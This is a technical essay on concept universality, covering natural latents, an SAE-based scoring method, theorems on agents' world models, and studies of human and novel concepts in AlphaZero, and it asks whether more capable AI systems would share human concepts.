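Kirchner's simplest case was the three words that share a topic. A weighted sum of a small transformer's activations recovered the topic perfectly. One way to find this feature's scope is to delete the feature and see which predictions get worse. That method finds only tokens 2 and 3, because the network predicts token 1 before it has any evidence of the topic. The result is the misfiled topic that adds an extra bit. Kirchner instead defined a feature's scope as all the tokens with which it has mutual information, which correctly gave all three.

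For larger tests he used the following steps:

1. Run 50,000 short texts through a network and record its activations at the last token.
2. Extract a few hundred features in each of three ways: with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which activations vary most, and with random directions as a control.
3. Turn each feature into a yes-or-no latent that is "on" for a chosen share of the texts.
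4. Assign scopes by mutual information and keep the most informative latents.
5. Calculate how many bits these latents save compared with storing each token separately, and report the best result over all choices of the share in step 3.

Kirchner began with artificial sequences of eight tokens containing seven planted latents. One latent applied to all eight tokens, two applied to four tokens each, and four applied to neighbouring pairs. Each was on 15% of the time. The SAE's features got 86% of the way to the planted latents' score. The features scored best when each was on for 15% of the sequences, so the score recovered the true rate without Kirchner supplying it. PCA and random directions did much worse.

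He then used TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, taking the first eight words of each. The SAE again scored best and random directions worst in both a small transformer and GPT-2 small, but the gaps were smaller. The SAE's top feature responded to "once upon a time there was a" and so was informative about the whole opening. PCA's top feature concerned only one position, indicating whether the last word was a function word such as "to".

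### Why PCA won on repeated words

PCA clearly beat the SAE on a task where GPT-2 small read five random words followed by a repeat of the first. The correct next word was the second word, which the model predicted 75% of the time. The words came from a list of 50, so the latent shared by positions 1 and 6, which is the repeated word, has an entropy of log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits.

Kirchner's method had four yes-or-no latents to describe this choice. The SAE's best features each responded to a single word, such as "gym" or "pen", so each was on for about 2% of the texts. Four such features carry only about 0.56 bits about the word. PCA's features were each on for about 20% of the texts, so four of them could carry up to 2.9 bits. When Kirchner shortened the list to eight words, PCA's lead shrank in proportion.

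With fifty features, the SAE could identify the word exactly. But all fifty would have the same scope, so they count as one latent under condensation. Kirchner therefore predicts that merging such families of features would improve the score. In comparisons between networks, a one-to-one count would treat a single fifty-way concept as fifty separate concepts.

He also tried three cases in which he expected no savings: random 12-token stretches of web text, template sentences whose blanks he filled independently, and two-digit addition, which GPT-2 can't do. Every method came within about 0.1 bits of storing the tokens separately. Token positions were probably the wrong variables for web text, because the fifth token of a random stretch has no fixed role, whereas the fifth word of a story opening often does. The web-text result therefore doesn't rule out shared concepts in ordinary text.

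The exact scores depended on how Kirchner weighted different questions, but the methods ranked the same across the settings he varied. He wrote that his score is "an eval metric, not evidence that concepts are real", and he thought the biggest gap was that he hadn't tested the agreement theorem.

He suggested comparing two SAEs trained on the same network with different seeds. Paulo and Belrose found that such SAEs can share as few as 30% of their features, so the comparison could show whether the remaining features still agree in groups, as the theorem allows. But agreement would not show that two learners share concepts, because both SAEs describe the same network.

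### Two networks and two passages

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of either agreement theorem on two independently trained networks. In 2025, Wentworth said that people who apply natural latents directly to language models are probably deeply confused about them. But in a discussion of *Calculating natural latents via resampling*, he said he expected people to use the theory by finding an internal signal with any available method, then checking whether it satisfies the conditions for a natural latent over some choice of variables. How to make that check in a large model was still an open question.

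A direct test could apply this outline to two networks, A and B, trained from different starting weights on separate samples of documents. Let X₁ and X₂ be two passages from the same document. Each network reads only X₁, and the researchers extract a latent from each network's activations (Λ_A and Λ_B) and round it to a limited number of values. The networks don't read X₂ because conditioning on a latent computed from both passages can create a relation between them. For example, two independent coin flips become perfectly related once someone knows whether they match.

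Because Λ_A is a function of X₁, one of the two redundancy errors is zero, and the bound that Wentworth and Lorell proved becomes

H(Λ_A|Λ_B) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|Λ_B) + H(Λ_A|X₂).

The first term on the right is B's mediation error, and the second is A's redundancy error. Researchers could estimate the redundancy error by training a predictor to recover Λ_A from the second passage. For the mediation error, they could compare how well one can predict the second passage from B's latent and from the whole first passage:

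I(X₁;X₂|Λ_B) = H(X₂|Λ_B) − H(X₂|X₁).

Suppose A's latent is a yes-or-no topic with an entropy of 1 bit, and both errors are 0.1 bits. Then knowing B's latent leaves at most 0.2 bits of uncertainty about A's. If B's latent is also a balanced yes-or-no variable, and the two disagree equally often in each direction, they can disagree on at most 3% of documents.

No pair of networks can violate this inequality, because it holds for any three-way relation between the passages and the latents. A measured violation would mean that an estimate was wrong. Experiments can test whether training produces latents with small errors, and whether those latents are especially likely to recur in a form that another network can use.

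### A result that would count against the hypothesis

The first version of the test should use artificial documents, so researchers know the right answer. In one dataset, the two passages could share a yes-or-no topic, and each passage could contain nine words that each indicate the topic correctly 90% of the time. In another, the passages could share three separate topics, with only one such word per topic in each passage.

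The passages share nearly the same amount of information in both datasets, about 0.99 bits in the first and 0.96 bits in the second. But the redundancy differs so much that only the first dataset has a good natural latent. In that dataset, knowing the second passage leaves less than 0.02 bits of uncertainty about the topic that most of the first passage's nine words indicate. In the other dataset, it leaves 0.68 bits of uncertainty about each of the first passage's three topic words.

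If naturalness helps explain why networks share concepts, A's and B's latents should match more closely in the first dataset. An equally close match in both datasets would suggest that the networks agree because both need the same information to predict the text, whether or not that information is natural. This result would not contradict the theorem, which doesn't rule out agreement on latents that aren't natural.

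The same comparison could then use features from ordinary language models. Researchers would calculate each feature's redundancy error from network A and the text alone, before looking at network B. They would then check whether the more redundant features have closer matches in B, comparing only features that are active equally often and affect A's predictions equally. The matching rule should allow only simple translations, because an unrestricted rule could succeed trivially. The researchers would also need baselines from repeated extractions and from untrained networks.

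The hypothesis would be in doubt if both networks predicted well and the method reliably recovered planted latents, but natural features matched between the networks no more often than comparable non-natural ones. It would also be in doubt if the networks regularly stored a planted natural latent only as part of a much larger record from which no simple translation could extract it. Either result would leave the theorem intact but remove the main reason for using it to explain concept universality.

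### Estimating entropy in high dimensions

Counting how often values occur together works only for small latents. Twenty yes-or-no features have more than a million possible combinations, so most combinations would occur at most once in 50,000 documents. If every value of B's latent occurred only once, B's latent would appear to determine A's perfectly, even if the two were unrelated.

Researchers can get a cautious estimate of the redundancy error by testing predictors on new documents, because a predictor's expected loss, measured in bits, can't be lower than the true conditional entropy. The mediation error is harder to estimate because it is the difference between two entropies. Overestimating the subtracted entropy, H(X₂|X₁), makes the mediation error look too small. In a 200-token passage, an overestimate of 0.01 bits per token adds up to 2 bits, twice the entropy of a balanced yes-or-no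 latent. Researchers can calculate the true entropy for artificial documents, but nobody knows it for ordinary text.

Redundancy estimates may be more reliable as rankings than as absolute values. *Reasoning as a Distribution* (2026), a paper on models that control robots, estimated the redundancy of five sets of demonstrations with two linear classifiers and a method based on nearest neighbours. The three methods gave different values but ranked the sets in the same order. This measure differs from the redundancy condition for natural latents, so the agreement may not carry over. If it did, researchers could test whether more natural features match better without a reliable value for the bound.

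Researchers also have to round continuous activations, and both error estimates depend on how finely they round. The stochastic definition of a natural latent would avoid this choice, but the known guarantee for converting a stochastic latent into a deterministic one is still too loose for most purposes.

### Choosing the variables

A single feature can rarely mediate between two passages of ordinary text, because the passages share a language, a subject, names and a style. Suppose they share 30 bits of information, and B's latent accounts for one of them. The mediation error is then 29 bits, and the bound implies nothing about a yes-or-no latent in A. Adding features to B's latent reduces the error, but a latent that includes the whole layer may only record the first passage. Researchers would therefore have to report how agreement changes with the size of B's latent.

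The division into X₁ and X₂ also determines which concepts can pass the test. If X₁ and X₂ are two long passages, the test favours concepts such as topic and style over the grammatical role of a word in one sentence. Kirchner's null result on web text shows how a poor division can hide shared concepts altogether. Researchers should fix the division before they look at the features. Otherwise, they could search for a division that makes a favoured feature look natural.

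### Which latents training selects

Even if networks learn natural latents, the theory doesn't predict which ones. Adragna gives the example of a collection of dogs. "Dog" is a natural latent over the whole collection, but the grey dogs with three legs share further properties, and so may any other subset. A collection of twenty dogs has more than a million subsets, and a network can't represent them all separately.

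Existing measurements show results that need explaining, such as which frequencies or representations a network learns for group arithmetic. Proofs about training explain some of these results, but the theorem on natural latents explains none.

Language models also share features that don't look like natural latents over long passages. Ognev and colleagues sorted 90 features from their joint dictionary by level of abstraction. Twenty-four concerned particular words, 51 phrases or grammar, and 15 topics or patterns of discourse. They didn't choose the 90 at random, so the proportions may not be typical. But a feature for one word or construction often can't be recovered from a distant passage, so redundancy between passages can't explain why several models have it. Condensation allows such a feature as a latent of narrow scope, but doesn't explain why training would produce it.

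A theory of selection would have to predict which latents a network learns, in what order and from how many examples, given the data, the network's size and the training method. Wentworth already wanted theorems about which systems learn which abstractions in 2021, but wrote that he wasn't sure exactly what to prove.

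## What each route can say about systems more capable than people

Proofs seem the natural way to learn about AI systems more capable than people, because nobody can experiment on systems that don't exist yet. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem on natural latents looks especially useful because it sets no limit on Bob's ability. It requires only that he make the same predictions as Alice about X₁ and X₂ and that his latent mediate between X₁ and X₂.

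Let Alice be a person and Bob a far more capable AI. If Alice's concept is a natural latent over X₁ and X₂, Bob's latent determines it, however much else he knows. But his latent may contain detail that hers lacks, and he may have latents over observations that she doesn't model. The AI would therefore have enough information to recover people's natural concepts, but people might not be able to express its concepts in their own terms.

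### When the AI predicts better

A more capable system should predict better than people, so the premise of equal predictions does not hold. The example of the machine that prints tickets in pairs shows two ways this can matter.

Alice believes paired tickets match in colour and carry unrelated 20-bit serial numbers. Under her distribution, the colour is a natural latent. Bob has discovered that the machine produces the second serial number by applying a fixed, reversible scramble to the first. Under his more accurate distribution, the colour no longer mediates between the tickets, because the first ticket reveals 20 more bits about the second. The natural latent is now the colour together with the serial number.

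Alice's colour is still a function of Bob's latent, because the proof only requires her latent to be redundant under Bob's distribution, and either ticket still shows the colour. Bob's extra information is all on the first ticket, since a natural latent is a function of X₁ alone. Alice can see that ticket, but she lacks the rule that connects the two serial numbers, which she might learn or might find too hard to compute.

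Now suppose instead that the colours differ in 11% of pairs. Alice may not know this, since 20 pairs in a row would all match about 10% of the time. She believes that the second ticket determines the colour of the first, but in reality it leaves

−0.11 log₂ 0.11 − 0.89 log₂ 0.89 ≈ 0.5 bits

of uncertainty, out of 1 bit. Bob could use the second ticket as his latent, and half the information about the first ticket's colour would then be missing from it.

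Alice's concept, "the colour of the pair", is also ambiguous when the two tickets differ in colour. Bob has a separate colour for each ticket, and the theorem doesn't determine which one she meant. People who direct an AI using a concept that rests on a false regularity could face the same problem wherever the regularity fails.

The guarantee is therefore most useful for things people already predict well, such as the temperature of a gas, and weakest where the AI most outperforms people.

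### Theorems that start from competence

Other theorems assume that a system is competent, so they should apply better as systems improve. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that an agent that makes good decisions under a wide range of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of it, which represents which variables affect which others and how strongly. One of their examples is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have received a new treatment. To make good decisions there without retraining, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how those diseases relate to symptoms.

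The proof recovers the causal model from the agent's choices. One tells the agent that a mixture of interventions has changed the environment, then varies the mixture until the agent's decision flips. The mixtures at which decisions flip reveal the structure and strength of the causal links. For an optimal agent, this recovers the full causal model of everything that affects its utility, except in finely tuned environments. For an agent that falls slightly short of the best expected utility, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to the shortfall, and the weakest links may be missing.

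These premises are demanding. The agent must cope with interventions on every variable in the environment, and the theorem covers only decisions that don't change the environment, such as a diagnosis.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, studied agents whose actions do change the environment. Their agents pursue sequences of subgoals in a world with finitely many states, which they can observe fully. Suppose that action a in state s leads to state s′ with an unknown probability P. To find P, one gives the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. It must try the action 100 times, and commit at the start to either at most k successes or more than k. If P is 0.3, a competent agent will choose "more than k" when k is well below 30 and "at most k" when k is well above 30. The point at which it switches gives an estimate P̂, whose error satisfies

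|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

Here n is the largest number of subgoals the agent can handle in sequence, and the agent's chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the error is at most 0.075. Raising n to 10,001 reduces this bound to 0.0075. At that depth, the error is at most about 0.022 even when δ = 0.9. An agent therefore needs an accurate model to succeed at long plans even a tenth as often as the best possible agent.

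The bound is less informative about rare events. With P = 0.001, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, it allows an error of up to 0.0047, nearly five times P. Agents that choose each action only for its immediate result need no such model. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can recover anything about P from the choices of an optimal agent of this kind.

Real agents may do well on most goals and fail completely on others, which makes the bound trivial. In a simulated world with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues still recovered accurate probabilities from such agents, as long as the agents did well on average. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to environments they can only partly observe.

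### From a shared world to shared concepts

Recovering the same world model from two agents would not show that they share concepts. In the theorem about general agents, the researcher supplies the list of states and the procedure fills in the probabilities of moving between them, so the agents could still group those states into quite different concepts. Richens and colleagues also note that their proof shows only that an agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan.

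*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) comes closer to a theorem about shared concepts. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening after one history and a 10% chance after another, equally common one. An agent whose memory doesn't distinguish the histories can bet correctly only half the time on average, while the best possible agent is right 90% of the time. An agent that does almost as well as the best one must therefore distinguish the histories in its memory.

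Nayebi applies this argument to two agents that face the same tasks. Suppose both become almost perfect at them, and neither keeps any distinction in memory that the tasks don't require. If the tests cover every distinction that matters, the agents' memory states must correspond one to one in the situations tested.

A two-way match between memories depends on the ban on unnecessary distinctions. If the ban applied only to a person, an AI's memory would determine the person's memory state, but not the other way round, which is the same asymmetry as between Alice and Bob. People are also far from perfect at any task where an AI greatly outperforms them, so the theorem guarantees no match at all for those tasks.

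These theorems leave a lot open. In chess, for example, a beginner and a grandmaster both know exactly what each move does to the board, but they have very different concepts of a good position.

### Human concepts in a self-taught chess player

DeepMind's AlphaZero program gives researchers a rare chance to study a superhuman system that didn't learn from human examples. It became far stronger at chess than any person by playing only against itself.

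In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) searched AlphaZero's network for concepts that people use. They defined 116 concepts, such as whether a player still has both bishops. They also used king safety and the other components of the score that Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, gives to a position. For each concept, they trained a linear readout of one layer's activations on up to 100,000 positions from human games, then tested it on 30,000 others. They repeated this for every layer and at many stages of AlphaZero's training.

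Many concepts were hard to predict from the raw board or from the untrained network, but became much easier to predict after about 32,000 of the million training steps. So the result can't come just from processing the same positions, although much of the similarity between language models may come from processing the same text. McGrath and colleagues also fitted AlphaZero's assessments of positions using only the number of each kind of piece. The value this gave each piece approached the one human players commonly use.

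This is good evidence that some human concepts are useful to a very different learner. But the match was incomplete, and for some concepts it weakened as AlphaZero improved. Stockfish's measure of threats became easier to predict at first and then harder, as did its measure of material (the total value of the pieces) in later layers. The researchers also extracted patterns from the later layers without reference to human concepts, and couldn't explain most of them. A readout finds only the concepts researchers think to test, and doesn't show that the network uses them.

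Separate training runs sometimes developed opposite preferences. In the Ruy Lopez chess opening, Black has two replies that many experts consider equally good. Two of four runs gave one reply a probability of about 90%, and the remaining two favoured the other reply almost as strongly. This shows that learners can diverge where the environment doesn't favour one answer, although a preference between moves isn't a concept.

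### New concepts taught to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. Their method has four steps:

1. Choose positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero prefer different moves. Compare the continuation that AlphaZero's search favours with worse ones that it considered.
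2. Find a direction in the network, using as few units as possible, along which activations are consistently higher in the favoured continuation, or consistently lower.
3. Train an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that exemplify this direction. Keep the direction only if the training helps that version to find the final version's moves in new examples.
4. Keep the direction only if activations from AlphaZero's own games can reconstruct it better than activations from human games can.

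The third step removed 97.6% of the candidates, and the fourth removed 27.1% of the rest. Many candidates may have been familiar ideas or have applied to only one position, so the 97.6% doesn't mean that nearly all of AlphaZero's concepts are unteachable.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world title holders, then tried to learn the remaining concepts. Each attempted four puzzles on each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, and then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

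| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Overall, the share of correct answers rose from 25% to 47%. Scores improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the same square. The advanced pawn left Black's king weaker, so White could later give up the queen, the most valuable piece, for a long-term advantage. Provoking a weakness is a familiar idea, but Schut and colleagues think this use of it may be new. The grandmaster who studied the concept solved none of the first four puzzles and two of the last four.

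Schut and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept. They acknowledge that the players may partly have learned to look for surprising moves in general. A comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero moves could have helped test this. The concepts had also already passed a test of whether a network could learn them. So the study suggests that people can learn some of AlphaZero's unfamiliar concepts, but it can't show what share they could learn.

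In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, an earlier version of the paper, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) also describe a concept that one player seems not to have learned, in which AlphaZero put control of space ahead of winning back lost material. They suggest several reasons why AlphaZero and people might value different things. AlphaZero learned against an equally strong opponent, never tires and gains nothing from winning quickly. People play against opponents who make mistakes, and they often choose a simpler line to save effort and reduce risk.

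### What today's models can tell us about stronger ones

Most of the evidence that networks share concepts comes from models that learned from human text, photographs, captions or labels, so this human data alone could explain why they share human concepts. Usama and Chang cite research that identifies overlap in data and tasks as a cause of similarity between models. If future systems learn more from their own experiments or from playing against themselves, this common influence will weaken, and a trend towards greater similarity among today's models may not continue.

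Comparisons with brains have a similar limitation. Nayebi cites studies in which networks that face more general task demands more closely match brain areas for vision, hearing, movement, memory and language. This supports convergence up to roughly human ability. Beyond that, the brain is a poor standard, because a network with better concepts than the brain's would score lower. But a lower score wouldn't show that the network's concepts were better, because an unusual design or training method could also cause it.

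Even among current models, greater competence doesn't always go with greater similarity. In Usama and Chang's comparison of language models, the average CKA was 0.897 on problems that at most four of the 14 models solved and 0.830 on problems that at least ten solved. Neighbour overlap showed the same pattern, and the pattern held when they added two models with about 70 billion parameters.

This counts against the simple explanation that models become alike because they have found the right answer. But untrained networks scored about as high, so much of the similarity may have little to do with learning. The pattern was also negligible for common-sense problems and reversed for mathematics, where the score was 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed must work in similar ways, while other kinds of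 problem allow several good approaches. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and it still needs an independent test. It would also fit the Ruy Lopez, where there were two good replies and the training runs split between them.

### The case for alien concepts and the case for convergence

Someone who expects alien concepts can accept all the theorems above. A better predictor finds structure where people see only noise, as with the serial numbers, and needs new latents to represent it. A system with more memory and computing power also doesn't need some human simplifications. For example, chess players who can't calculate far ahead need rules of thumb about material, but stronger players can make more exceptions to them. AlphaZero's match with some of Stockfish's measures weakened, as one would expect if it outgrew such rules. A far more capable AI could therefore have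 enough information to reconstruct human concepts but not use them in its own reasoning.

The case for convergence starts from the fact that the AI and people live in the same world. Any system that is competent over long plans needs accurate information about how that world works. Where human predictions are already accurate and a human concept is natural, the AI can't account for the same observations without information that determines the concept. AlphaZero arrived at the usual values of the chess pieces without seeing a human game, and grandmasters seem to have learned some of its new ideas from only four examples each. On this view, more capable systems share concepts with people and add new ones, many of which people can learn.

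The case for convergence seems stronger for information than for how a system divides that information into concepts. Neither the world-model theorems nor the chess studies show that capable systems must divide it in one way. The case for alien concepts is strongest where people predict badly, but those areas also have the least evidence. Chess is a small domain with fixed rules and complete information, so AlphaZero is a limited guide to systems that act in the real world.

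Researchers could test part of this disagreement by training two self-taught players separately, extracting from each the concepts that are absent from human games, and checking how many appear in both. They would need to compare this overlap with the overlap between repeated extractions from a single player. Mathematics would be another good place to try this, because AI now surpasses people in parts of it, and a correct proof doesn't show which concepts the system used to find it.

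If the same new concepts recurred across capable systems, those systems would share concepts that people lack. That would support universality, even though the systems would be less like us than we might hope. If each system had its own new concepts, people who had learned one system's concepts would have to start again with the next.
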